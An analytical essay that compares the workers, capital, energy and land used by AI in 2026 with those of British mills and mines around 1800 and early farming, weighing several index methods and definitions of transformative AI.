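AI's share of the world's energy is growing quickly. Britain's coal output took about 33 years to double in the second half of the eighteenth century, while AI sites used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. But the agency expects slower growth from here. Rediff's *AI Boom Could Push Data Centre Carbon Emissions Up 70 per cent* (2026) reports that AI data centres could need another 350 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. That would bring their total to about 500 terawatt-hours, or 1,250 with losses. The larger figure is 0.6% to 0.7% of the world's energy, still less than British coal's share in 1800.

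The forecast is cautious because of physical delays. Spencer and Singh report waits of two to three years for transformers, about five for gas turbines, and five to ten for a grid connection in many places. They also expect the shortage of memory for AI chips to last until at least late 2027. They think demand could exceed their projections after 2030, once manufacturers have caught up. Demand could also exceed them if AI speeds up the building of factories and power stations, but that would be an effect of AI and wouldn't show that its inputs are already large.

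### Output per unit of energy

A terawatt-hour does more in some periods than in others, so equal amounts of energy aren't equivalent across periods. Contucci and colleagues measure countries' output per kilowatt-hour by dividing GDP by energy use, so a country with a higher figure produces more value from the same energy.

In England and Wales, economic output per kilowatt-hour of energy was about $0.21 before industrialisation. It fell to $0.11 in the early phases of the coal and steam era, because energy use grew faster than output, and recovered only to about $0.13. Italy, which industrialised later, had no such fall in the same period. Countries with available records also had no such fall when electricity spread in the late nineteenth century or when microelectronics spread in the twentieth. Their output per kilowatt-hour changed more smoothly and mostly rose.

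Contucci and colleagues attribute the difference to whether scientific theory came before the technology. Engineers built steam engines before physicists had a theory of heat, so the machines were profitable but wasteful. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory of electromagnetism before anyone built a large electric grid. They argue that AI resembles steam because companies are deploying it without understanding why it works as well as it does, and they think output per unit of energy could fall again.

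Waste alone can't explain why the ratio fell in Britain, though, because steam engines became several times more efficient between Newcomen's time and 1850, while the ratio was falling. The fall is easier to explain by a change in what the country made and burned. Coal was cheap, and iron-making and other trades that need a lot of heat grew faster than the rest of the economy. Contucci and colleagues also have only one example of an industrial revolution that came before its science, which is too few to separate their explanation from others.

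More efficient steam engines may even have increased the demand for coal. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that an engine that needs less coal makes steam power cheaper, so people find more uses for it. Spencer and Singh see the same effect in AI. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, yet energy consumption at AI sites rose by half in 2025 as people gave the models more and harder work. A terawatt-hour in 2026 therefore produces far more AI output than it did in 2024, so growth in AI's energy use understates growth in its output.

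AI still uses too little energy to repeat the fall in Britain's output per unit of energy, which nearly halved. The world produces about $117 trillion of output from 182,000 terawatt-hours of energy, or $0.64 per kilowatt-hour (in today's dollars, so not comparable with the British figures). To match that average, AI's 375 terawatt-hours would have to bring in about $240 billion of output a year. If they produced nothing, the world's ratio would be only 0.2% lower than without them.

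AI's effects on the rest of the economy could matter more, and they may raise the ratio. Spencer and Singh use forecasts in which AI makes world GDP 1.3% to 3.8% higher in 2035 than it would otherwise be. They estimate that this would raise energy demand by only 0.9% to 2.6%, excluding the data centres' own electricity, because most of the extra output would come from services in rich countries, which use little energy per dollar of output.

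## Land

Data centres use a lot of energy in a small area, so the commenter's claim looks weakest on land. OpenAI's campus at Abilene will draw more than forty times the combined power of all British steam engines in 1800, but a person could walk across the site in half an hour.

### The campuses

Epoch AI measured three campuses by tracing the edge of the cleared ground on satellite images. Its outlines include neighbouring substations but not power plants further away. xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis covers 39 hectares (a hectare is 100 metres by 100 metres), Abilene covers 350, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana covers 1,100. The main buildings at Abilene cover only about a tenth of the site.

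OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* gives 108 acres for Trident, a Colorado campus that its developer has since abandoned. An anonymous tracker, *Every data center we're tracking*, lists a campus at Hamlet, North Carolina, and the proposed La Osa project in Arizona, but its figures deserve less trust.

| Campus | Hectares | Planned power, gigawatts | Hectares per gigawatt |
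|---|---|---|---|
| Trident (abandoned) | 44 | 0.5 | 87 |
| Colossus 1 | 39 | 0.3 | 130 |
| Hamlet | 324 | 2.2 | 145 |
| Abilene | 350 | 1.2 | 290 |
| La Osa (proposed) | 1,365 | 3 | 455 |
| Hyperion | 1,100 | 2 | 550 |

Together, the six need about 350 hectares per gigawatt. The Uptime Institute (2026) likewise expects a gigawatt campus to cover millions of square metres, or hundreds of hectares. Much of the variation comes from how much spare land developers buy. Data Center Frontier's *Land and Expand* describes a campus where Applied Digital will put its first 300 megawatts on more than 500 acres. That is about 670 hectares per gigawatt, but the company bought the extra land for later stages.

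AI needs about 48 gigawatts of capacity to use 200 terawatt-hours in 2026, at the average draw of 48%. At 350 hectares per gigawatt, that capacity would cover 170 square kilometres. The lowest and highest ratios of land to capacity in the table would give 40 and 260 square kilometres.

Andy Masley, a blogger, gives a much higher figure even though he thinks worries about data centres' land use are mistaken. He expects all American data centres, including those that don't run AI, to occupy about 1,400 square miles (3,600 square kilometres) by 2028. His own figures for Loudoun County, Virginia, make this hard to believe. Loudoun has by far the largest concentration of data centres anywhere, and they take up 3% of its land, or about 40 square kilometres. His national total is ninety times that area. He may be counting land that companies own but haven't built on.

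### Power stations, chip plants and mines

A campus depends on land elsewhere, and each addition makes the total less certain:

1. Masley estimates that gas plants for all American data centres in 2028 would take up 12 to 40 square miles, and solar farms up to 5,000. He assumes 450 terawatt-hours of demand, so AI's 200 would need four-ninths as much. The upper figures then come to about 50 square kilometres for gas and 5,800 for solar. The solar figure includes the extra panels needed for a steady supply, and is an upper limit, since coal and gas supply most of data centres' power now.
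2. Samsung's complex at Pyeongtaek in South Korea, one of the largest chip plants in the world, covers about 290 hectares. If AI needed twenty plants of that size, which is surely too many, they would cover about 60 square kilometres.
3. Satellite mapping led by Victor Maus, a researcher in Vienna, found about 100,000 square kilometres of mines worldwide. AI investment is about 0.9% of world output, so AI's share of that land might be 1%, or 1,000 square kilometres. This is generous, because coal and gold mines make up much of the total and AI hardware uses little of either. The excess leaves some room for gas wells, which the map doesn't cover.

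| Land counted | Total with gas power, square kilometres | Share of Great Britain's area | Total with solar power, square kilometres | Share of Great Britain's area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campuses | 170 | 0.08% | 170 | 0.08% |
| Plus power stations | 220 | 0.1% | 5,970 | 2.9% |
| Plus chip plants | 280 | 0.1% | 6,030 | 2.9% |
| Plus mines | 1,280 | 0.6% | 7,030 | 3.4% |

These totals leave out power lines. A strip 50 metres wide and 50 kilometres long covers 2.5 square kilometres, nearly as much as the Abilene campus, but farmers can still use most of the ground under the wires.

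Early farmers' fields covered a small part of the Fertile Crescent. A hectare of early wheat or barley probably yielded between 500 and 1,000 kilograms a year, and each person ate about 200. Allowing for seed and fallow fields, each person needed about half a hectare. The commenter's 100,000 to a million people therefore farmed 500 to 5,000 square kilometres, not counting pasture. AI's campuses, gas plants and chip plants together cover less than 500 square kilometres. Including mines brings AI's total within the farmers' range, and only solar power takes it above 5,000. The people who left Africa lived off far more land. At one to ten square kilometres each, 3,000 to 30,000 foragers would have ranged over 3,000 to 300,000 square kilometres.

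The world's supply of land, unlike its workforce, capital and energy, has hardly grown since the Stone Age. AI and the past transitions therefore rank in the same order whether land use is measured as an area or as a share of the world's land.

Great Britain covers 209,000 square kilometres, so AI uses less than 1% as much land, even counting its mines. But most of the island was farmland and moor, and the core of early industry occupied very little of it. Colquhoun counted 143 water-powered cotton mills in 1788. At two hectares each, they would have covered less land than the Abilene campus. Coal mines took up more. If a typical mine raised 10,000 tons a year and occupied five hectares, the 15 million tons mined in 1800 came from about 75 square kilometres. AI's campuses cover about twice as much land as those mills and mines combined.

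### Coal instead of woodland

Early industry could expand on so little land because coal replaced fuel that would otherwise have had to be grown. Before coal, nearly everything people made came from plants or animals, and so did the heat for smelting metal. The historian Tony Wrigley explains in VoxEU that plants capture less than half a percent of the sunlight that reaches them. Adam Smith and David Ricardo expected growth to stop because labour and capital could increase but land could not, so each addition of either would eventually yield less than the one before.

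Historians measure how much land coal saved by its woodland equivalent, the area of forest that people would have had to crop each year for the same heat. Wrigley (2010), in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, put this at two to three million acres for English coal in 1700 and 11 million in 1800, more than a third of England. Times Higher Education's *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise* cites 15 million from the same book. The figures agree if the larger one includes Wales and Scotland, because Britain mined 15 million tons of coal and Wrigley's estimates work out at about one acre per ton.

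Later estimates of the woodland equivalent of British coal are larger. Theodoridis, Warde and Kander (2018), in *Trade and overcoming land constraints in British industrialization*, argue that Wrigley's assumed yield of two tons of dry wood per acre is too high and that 0.85 to 1.2 tons is more realistic. They conclude that British coal in about 1832 was equivalent to 90 to 127 million acres of woodland, roughly twice the area of Great Britain.

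| Estimate | Dry wood per acre each year, tons | Woodland to replace British coal in 1800, million acres | Share of Great Britain's area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrigley | 2 | 15 | 29% |
| Clark and Jacks | 1.27 | 17 | 33% |
| Theodoridis and colleagues | 0.85 to 1.2 | 44 to 62 | 85% to 120% |

The last two columns multiply each estimate's ratio of acres to coal by the coal output of 1800. Lower yields explain only part of the gap between the estimates. The totals in Theodoridis and colleagues also imply that it takes about three and a half tons of wood to replace a ton of coal, while Wrigley's imply two. Two seems more accurate, because air-dried firewood contains roughly half as much heat as good coal. Combining the yields in Theodoridis and colleagues with Wrigley's ratio of wood to coal would give 25 to 35 million acres in 1800, or between half and two-thirds of Great Britain. Warde (2025),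 in *The rise of coal*, reaches a similar result by a different method. Around 1800 people burned about ten times as much coal as wood, and about a tenth of the country was wooded, so replacing the coal would have required covering all of England with trees.

Economic historians also disagree about whether this matters. Clark and Jacks, in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, calculate that replacing the coal burned in English homes in the 1860s with wood would have taken 25 million acres, almost all of England's farmland. But England could have bought the wood from the Baltic and Canada, which would have roughly doubled household fuel costs and reduced GDP by about 2%. Industry would have lost at least another 4% of GDP if it had kept using as much energy, though they think ironmaking would more likely have moved abroad. They acknowledge that such calculations become less reliable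 the further they depart from what happened, and their case also relies on how much wood Baltic and Canadian forests produce today. Still, it shows that a woodland equivalent measures the land people would have needed without coal or imported fuel, which may be more than the land coal saved.

At Wrigley's rate of one acre of woodland per ton of coal, the 61 million tonnes of coal behind AI's 2026 electricity are equivalent to about 60 million acres of woodland. That is four times his figure for British coal in 1800 and more than the area of Great Britain. This would support the commenter's claim about land, but it counts energy twice, because the woodland figure is the coal figure in other units.

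### Rents that barely rose

Rents are better evidence that land became less important, because they show what people paid to use it. During industrialisation, Britain's population, wages and capital stock grew quickly while its land area stayed the same. If the economy had still depended on land as much as before, growing demand for a fixed supply of land should have pushed rents up sharply, but they stayed nearly flat.

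In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) model the English economy from 1250 to 1870. They estimate that productivity grew by 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. They conclude that much of the increase in output growth came from land becoming less important in production, rather than from faster productivity growth.

Imports might also have kept rents down, since cotton or timber grown abroad leaves British fields free for other uses. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz estimated that imports of cotton, sugar and timber saved Britain 25 to 30 million acres. But coal saved about twice as much land in 1832, even on the lower estimate of how much wood it takes to replace a ton of coal. Theodoridis and colleagues find that, once coal is included, Britain's exports embodied more land than its imports by 1849.

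A transition can be large partly because it needs little land. Farming, by contrast, spread by taking over land, so the area under crops was a fair measure of its progress. Area was a poor measure for industry and is probably a poor one for AI. According to Masley, data centres in Loudoun County bring in 38% of the county's general fund revenue from 3% of its land. Land is also a tiny part of a site's cost. Masley describes a Pennsylvania farmer who turned down $60,000 an acre from data-centre developers. At that price, Abilene's 875 acres would have cost about $53 million, or 0.1% of the roughly $49 billion that 1.2 gigawatts of capacity cost on Van Nieuwerburgh's figures.

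### Land with a grid connection

Developers could reply that farmland is plentiful but suitable land is not. A site needs a high-voltage connection, cooling, fibre-optic cable and council approval. Power availability and a shortage of workers remain the main obstacles, but local opposition is adding to them, according to *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation*, a report in the trade magazine EC&M.

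American towns blocked or delayed 75 data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to a Data Center Watch count reported in Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). More than 300 cities, towns and counties have imposed bans or moratoriums, and in July New York's governor paused state permits for sites that draw 50 megawatts or more. New Brunswick, New Jersey, rejected even a small data centre of 27,000 square feet, less than two weeks after residents learned of it. In California, local governments have passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans since June, according to CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026).

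The $130 billion is more than a fifth of Goldman's estimate of American AI investment in 2026. But companies would have spent it over several years, and some of the projects are only delayed. Refusals also move some construction to other places. Aurora, Colorado, passed a moratorium on 23 November but left undeveloped land in the east of the city open to data centres. Hours before the vote, Microsoft had applied to build a data centre inside the restricted area. EC&M expects Texas to gain from restrictions elsewhere.

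Location limited early industry too. Before canals and railways, coal carried by road doubled in price within ten miles of the mine, which made it too expensive to burn in much of Britain. Investors built canals in response. Some AI developers are now building their own power supply, which reduces their dependence on the grid. In March, the Japanese investment company SoftBank broke ground on a planned 10-gigawatt campus on the site of a former uranium-enrichment plant in Piketon, Ohio, with 9.2 gigawatts of gas power beside it.

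## Combining the four measures

AI has far more capital than early farming had but uses less land, so the comparison depends on which input is measured. Adding up the inputs, as the commenter proposed, would require converting workers, hectares and the other inputs to a common unit and deciding how much each one counts. Britain's cotton mills and coal mines around 1800 are the best test case because rough figures exist for all four of their inputs.

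### A weighted product of ratios

Ratios have no units, so one solution is to divide AI's amount of each input by the earlier industry's, raise each ratio to a weight, and multiply the results:

$$I = \left(\frac{L_1}{L_0}\right)^{a}\left(\frac{K_1}{K_0}\right)^{b}\left(\frac{E_1}{E_0}\right)^{c}\left(\frac{T_1}{T_0}\right)^{d}$$

*L* is workers, *K* capital, *E* energy and *T* land. The subscript 1 means AI and 0 means the earlier industry. The weights add up to one, so AI scores 2 if it has twice as much of all four as the earlier industry.

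The justification comes from the Cobb-Douglas production function, which the mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas published in 1928. With energy and land included, it is

$$Y = A\,L^{a}K^{b}E^{c}T^{d}$$

where *Y* is output and *A* is the state of technology. Dividing one industry's output by another's gives *I* times the ratio of their technologies. *I* is therefore how many times as much AI would produce if it had the same technology as the mills and mines.

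In this formula an extra worker adds *aY/L* to output. If competition pushes the wage *w* to the same level, then *wL/Y = a*, so the weight on labour is the share of income that goes to wages. By the same reasoning, each of the other weights is its factor's share of income.

In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) calculated British wages and rents from historical records and treated the rest of national income as profit. In the late eighteenth century, wages took about 60% and profits 20%, which leaves 20% for rent. Energy has no share of its own, because money spent on coal becomes the wages, profits and rents of the mines. But 15 million tons of coal at around fifteen shillings a ton would have cost about £11 million, or 5% of Britain's national income. Assigning energy 5% and reducing the other shares in proportion gives weights of 0.57 for labour, 0.19 for capital, 0.05 for energy and 0.19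 for land.

| Input | AI, 2026 | Mills and mines, about 1800 | Ratio of amounts | Ratio of world shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1.6 million | 140,000 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Capital | $1.8 trillion | $2 billion | 900 | 5 |
| Fuel, terawatt-hours a year | 500 | 5 | 100 | 3.1 |
| Land, square kilometres | 280 | 78 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The figure of 1.6 million AI workers is the geometric mean of a range from 700,000 to 3.6 million. The British capital figure is ten times the value of the cotton mills, a guess meant to cover the mines generously. AI's fuel is what power stations would burn to supply its electricity, and its land includes campuses, gas plants and chip plants. The last column divides each input by the world total at the time, except capital, which is divided by one year's world output.

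In absolute amounts, the index is

$$11.4^{0.57} \times 900^{0.19} \times 100^{0.05} \times 3.6^{0.19} = 4.00 \times 3.64 \times 1.26 \times 1.28 \approx 23$$

and in world shares it is

$$1.5^{0.57} \times 5^{0.19} \times 3.1^{0.05} \times 3.6^{0.19} = 1.26 \times 1.36 \times 1.06 \times 1.28 \approx 2.3$$

The two results differ by a factor of ten because the world's workforce, output and energy use, combined with the same weights, have grown about tenfold since 1800. With rough weights for a rich country today (0.55 for labour, 0.35 for capital, and 0.05 each for energy and land), the results are 55 and 2.5.

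The formula's main weakness is that it lets plenty of one input make up for too little of another. Economists measure how far this is possible by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of capital to labour changes when their relative cost changes by 1%. It is always 1 in Cobb-Douglas, but Allen estimated about 0.2 for Britain in 1810. English and Indian weavers of the 1760s used similar looms even though English wages were much higher. Every new job in a British town also required housing and streets, which extra workers could not replace.

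A more general formula allows a lower elasticity:

$$I = \left(a\,l^{-4} + b\,k^{-4} + c\,e^{-4} + d\,t^{-4}\right)^{-1/4}$$

The lowercase letters are the four ratios, and the power of −4 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2. AI's 900-fold lead in capital now barely affects the index, which depends mostly on the inputs where AI leads least. The index falls to 5.4 in absolute amounts and 1.7 in world shares. These values are probably too low, because Allen's 0.2 applies only to labour and capital, and an industry can use less land by building upwards.

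The weighted product also fails for the first modern humans, because they had almost no capital, which makes AI's capital ratio, and therefore the index, absurdly large.

### Everything in money

Prices already put workers, machines, fuel and land into one unit, so the inputs can be added as yearly costs:

$$C = wL + iK + pE + rT$$

Here *w* is the yearly wage, *p* the price of energy, *r* the rent of land, and *i* the yearly cost of each dollar of capital, including wear and a return to the owner. Counting only the cost of a year's use of the capital avoids adding a stock to flows.

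| Yearly cost, billions of today's dollars | AI, 2026 | Mills and mines, about 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 120 | 0.44 |
| Use of capital | 450 | 0.2 |
| Energy | 16 | 0.05 |
| Land | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Total | 586 | 0.69 |

The British wage bill assumes that mill hands and miners earned the national average of about $3,100 a year, which is too high for the many children among them. Allen puts the return on British capital near 10% in the late eighteenth century. The AI estimate assumes average pay of $75,000, electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, and a capital cost of 25% a year, made up of 15 points for wear and 10 for return. Van Nieuwerburgh used the same 10% return to work out how much revenue AI needs, according to The Indian Express.

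AI costs about 850 times as much as the British industries did. Its cost is 0.5% of world output, compared with 0.11% for theirs, so its share is about 4.5 times as large.

The method works only if prices measure how much an input contributes. One AI worker counts as much as 24 mill hands in this total, partly because AI workers are more skilled, but also because wages in all trades have risen since 1800. The total also leaves out unpaid inputs, such as a farming family's own labour. For early farmers, there are no prices to add up.

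### Everything in energy

The historian Ian Morris uses energy to compare societies that had no money. Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, scored Eastern and Western societies from 14,000 BC to AD 2000 on four traits. These were the energy each person captured, the size of the largest city, the capacity to make war, and information technology. The leading society in 2000 got 250 points for each trait, and every other society got points in proportion. For energy, the formula is

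$$\text{score} = 250 \times \frac{e}{230{,}000}$$

where *e* is kilocalories per person per day in food, fuel and raw materials, and 230,000 is the American figure for 2000. Western foragers of 14,000 BC captured about 4,000 kilocalories and scored 4. Britain in 1800 captured 38,000 and scored 41. Morris weighted the four traits equally, as an earlier index by the anthropologist Raoul Naroll had done, because he saw no good reason to prefer one. He later went further. Morris (2022), in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, argues that every kind of prosperity comes down to energy, since nobody can have any of it without eating.

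To turn this into a measure of inputs, multiply energy per person by the number of workers and add the fuel for the machines:

$$E_{\text{total}} = eN + F$$

1. At 38,000 kilocalories a day, a British worker used about 16,000 kilowatt-hours a year. For 140,000 workers that is 2.3 terawatt-hours, and the engines' coal brings it to 7.3.
2. At the American rate, an AI worker uses about 98,000 kilowatt-hours a year. For 1.6 million workers that is 156 terawatt-hours, and fuel for the data centres brings it to 656.
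3. AI's total is therefore 90 times as large in absolute terms. It is about 0.36% of the world's energy use, compared with 0.13% for the mills and mines, or 2.8 times as large by share.

Energy is the only one of these units that can be used for comparisons as far back as the Stone Age. But a joule of food counts the same whether an engineer or a miner eats it, and an efficient machine counts for less than a wasteful one that does the same work. Using Morris's per-person scores directly would be worse. Morris estimates 36,000 kilocalories per person per day for the Yangzi delta in 1800, only slightly below Britain's figure. The delta had no steam engines, so a society's average energy use could hardly have revealed industrialisation at its start.

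### Without a single number

It is also possible to refuse to combine the inputs. On this rule, AI is larger than an earlier transition only if it has at least as much of every input:

$$\frac{L_1}{L_0} \ge 1, \quad \frac{K_1}{K_0} \ge 1, \quad \frac{E_1}{E_0} \ge 1, \quad \frac{T_1}{T_0} \ge 1$$

A transition that exceeds another on all four measures ranks higher under any choice of weights, provided that more of an input counts for more. AI exceeds the mills and mines on all four, in both amounts and shares, unless its workforce is near the low estimate of 700,000, which would put its share of the world's workers below theirs. The comparison with early farming in absolute amounts is inconclusive, because AI has more workers, capital and energy but less land. This method doesn't settle whether a small deficit in one input matters more than a huge lead in another.

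The result against Britain also depends on how much of British industry counts as the early core. Industry as a whole had 1.4 million workers and burned about 61 terawatt-hours of coal. In Allen's figures, profits were 20% of national income and capital returned about 10%, which implies that Britain's total capital was worth about two years of national income, or $50 billion. The results below assume that industry owned a fifth of that capital and used twice as much land as the mills and mines.

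| Method | Mills and mines: amounts | Mills and mines: world shares | All British industry: amounts | All British industry: world shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted product, weights from 1800 | 23 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 0.35 |
| Weighted product, weights from today | 55 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 0.34 |
| Money | 850 | 4.7 | 98 | 0.55 |
| Energy | 90 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 0.24 |

Each number is AI's total divided by Britain's. The guesses about industry's capital and land have little effect on the result, since doubling industry's capital would lower the weighted product by only 12% with the 1800 weights.

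In absolute amounts, AI is larger in every row, so the commenter's "comparable or significantly larger" is right on that basis. In world shares, AI is two to five times as large as the mills and mines but only a quarter to a half as large as all British industry, whichever method one uses. By share, "comparable" is therefore fair, but "larger" depends on whether early industry means only the mills and mines or all British industry.

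### Old weights and new weights

Factor shares change over time, so the result of a comparison across two centuries depends on which year's shares are used as weights. Statisticians call this the index-number problem. Allen's model of British growth uses 68% for labour, 10% for capital and 22% for land in 1770, and 58%, 32% and 10% in 1860. If energy keeps its 5%, the absolute index for AI against the mills and mines is 15 with the 1770 shares and 43 with the 1860 shares. The inputs are the same, but capital, where AI leads most, has about three times as much weight in 1860.

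By the yearly costs above, capital accounts for 77% of AI's costs, wages for 20% and energy for 3%. Weighting the inputs by these shares gives an index of about 350, much further than the result from an eighteenth-century mill owner's weights. Both sets of weights are valid, but the older set compares AI with Britain by what was scarce in 1800, and the newer set by what is scarce now.

The Törnqvist index, a common compromise, averages the old and new shares. Averaging the weights from 1800 and today gives 36. Economists have proved that such an average is exact for the production function Allen preferred, in which factor shares can change.

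Estimates also differ on how much British shares changed. Allen finds that labour's share fell to about half by the middle of the nineteenth century while capital's share more than doubled, but Crafts finds that labour's share changed little during industrialisation. If Crafts is right, the choice of date within that period matters less. The choice between British weights and AI's own still matters a great deal when the measures are absolute amounts. The weights matter less when the measures are world shares, because AI's four ratios are closer together, and the index stays between 2.1 and 3.9 for every set of weights above.

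### Counting the same thing twice

Morris requires the traits in an index to be independent. If an index already includes a state's population and its total wealth, for example, it shouldn't also include wealth per head, which can be calculated from those two. The four inputs to AI break this rule in several ways.

Chips are the most obvious overlap. Their price includes the labour of the people who make them, so counting chips as capital and chip workers as workforce counts that labour twice. The same is true of data centres and construction workers. The overlap would be small in an old industry, whose machines were mostly built years before, but more than half of AI's capital dates from 2026. The people who make chips and servers and build data centres are roughly 40% of AI's workforce, and leaving them out lowers the index by a quarter, to about 17 in absolute amounts and 1.7 in world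 shares. Leaving them out also makes the comparison fairer, because the British figure of 140,000 doesn't include the people who built the engines and spinning machines.

The land under power stations is counted twice, because the price of electricity already covers its rent. It makes up 50 of AI's 280 square kilometres, so removing it lowers the index by only 4%. The British figures have a similar overlap, since coal miners' work is counted as labour and again in the fuel they dug.

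Counting digital workers as well as chips would distort the index more. Adding the central estimate of 40 million digital workers to AI's workforce, and crediting Britain's steam engines with the work of 350,000 men, would triple the index in absolute amounts, although the number of chips and engines would be the same.

No rule removes every overlap, but applying one consistently helps. Like the British figures, an index can count equipment and the people who run it, and leave out the people who made it. Or it can trace everything back to labour and land, which would require knowing how many hours of work went into every chip and spindle.

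### How wrong the ancient figures could be

The figures for early farming are much less reliable than those for Britain, and the errors in the worst of them might be larger than the difference made by any choice of method. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reviewed the evidence on growth before modern records in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and called the data "mostly extremely unreliable". As far as he could tell, the population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC in a well-known 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

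Some of the numbers also depend on the theories that people use them to test. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas supplied much of the world population data that economists use, preferred a figure for the year 1 partly because it fitted a smoothly accelerating curve. Such a curve in their data is therefore partly a result of their assumption.

Errors of this kind distort growth rates most, as a commenter on Garfinkel's review showed. If population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000-fold. If the population in the year 0 was higher than the standard estimate and only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold. An error of a factor of two or so at one date thus changes the implied earlier growth more than a hundredfold. Hanson's growth modes depend on such rates, while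 the commenter's claim about AI depends only on the size of the inputs at one time.

Morris is more confident. He thinks his scores are probably within 10% of the truth and certainly within 20%. To check, he raised all the Western scores by 20% and lowered all the Eastern ones by the same amount, then did the reverse. Both versions led to conclusions he considered impossible, such as imperial Rome almost matching the Japan of 1900. But this tests only errors that push East and West in opposite directions, so it can't rule out that all the ancient scores are too high.

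The comparison with early farming holds even if the estimates are off by much more than 20%. Nobody knows the first farmers' factor shares, so the 1800 weights serve as a stand-in. With those weights, AI's index relative to the first farmers is between 5 and 67 in absolute amounts and between about 0.01 and 0.1 in world shares. These ranges span the lowest to highest estimates for all four of the farmers' inputs.

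Since the weights add up to one, multiplying every input by the same number multiplies the index by that number. The absolute result would reverse only if every input for the farmers were five times its highest estimate. That would mean five million people, probably about the population of the whole world at the time. The result by share would reverse only if their inputs were less than a tenth of the lowest estimates. An error of a factor of two, or even four, in the ancient population would change neither result.

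The result could depend more on the weights than on the data. A large weight on capital would bring AI's combined share closer to the farmers', because capital is the only input for which the two ranges overlap. On the other three inputs, AI's share is smaller than even the low end of the farmers' ranges, so AI's combined share could be larger only if capital had nearly all the weight.

Some scholars object to such measurements altogether. Morris reports that Moses Finley, a historian of antiquity, dismissed measuring Greek and Roman growth as a "schoolboy version of Adam Smith", and that David Graeber and David Wengrow, in *The Dawn of Everything*, called measuring ancient incomes "a bit silly". Their objection applies more to precise scores than to a comparison where one side is at least five times as large as the other.

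## Whether large inputs mean large effects

AI already uses more workers, capital, fuel and land than Britain's mills and mines did around 1800, but that doesn't make it transformative by the usual definitions, which concern what AI can do or what it changes.

### What "transformative" means

The definition that most later writers borrow or adapt comes from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called AI transformative if it brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

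1. AI systems could do everything human scientists do, without help, in developing another technology that people come to see as the main cause of such a transition.
2. AI systems could do, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of its wages.
3. A technology based on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main cause of such a transition.

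The first two conditions concern abilities, so AI could meet them before it had much effect. None of the three conditions depends on how many people, chips or dollars went into AI.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) found such definitions of transformative AI too vague, partly because consultants were already calling AI's effect on banks "transformative". They proposed three grades, which differ in how broad and how extreme the change is. All three require a change that is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try.

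| Grade | What changes | Past example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, typically with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The measures of human progress and well-being, to an extreme degree | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

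Only the highest grade fits the transitions in Hanson's history. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of existing AI in surveillance or weapons could be enough to reach the lowest, without further technical progress. They also doubt that any single technology has reached the highest grade alone. Hanson traces each past transition to one underlying innovation, but they found no agreement among historians that steam alone caused the industrial revolution. Clusters of technologies seem to have caused such transitions, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI may be more like a method that produces a cluster.

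### Two programmes with narrow effects

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak in 1944, most of them construction workers. It cost about $2 billion over five years, and in its most expensive year it took up 0.4% of American GDP. Its uranium enrichment site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, drew about 300 megawatts at its peak in 1945, equivalent to 2.6 terawatt-hours a year. This was about 1% of US electricity generation, far less than the seventh often given in popular histories. The project's main sites covered roughly 2,000 square kilometres. Three-quarters of this was at Hanford, Washington, where the army wanted empty land around its plutonium reactors.

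The Apollo programme also cost about 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, 1966. It employed about 400,000 people, most of them at contractors. It had no plant like Oak Ridge, so its electricity use is harder to establish. If its workers had used as much as the average American industrial worker of the time, it would have needed about 9 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.8% of US electricity output. This is probably too high, because aluminium smelters and chemical plants raise the average. Apollo occupied about 1,100 square kilometres, nearly all of it empty ground around the launch site in Florida and a rocket-testing site in Mississippi.

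| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 130,000 | 400,000 | 700,000 to 3.6 million worldwide |
| Share of American GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Share of American electricity | 1% | Under 1% | About 2% |
| Land, square kilometres | 2,000 | 1,100 | 170 worldwide (campuses only) |

The electricity figure for AI is based on the assumption that the United States accounts for the same share of AI's consumption as of all data centres' consumption. As a share of GDP, AI is more than four times as large as either programme, but its campuses worldwide cover less land than the Oak Ridge reservation did.

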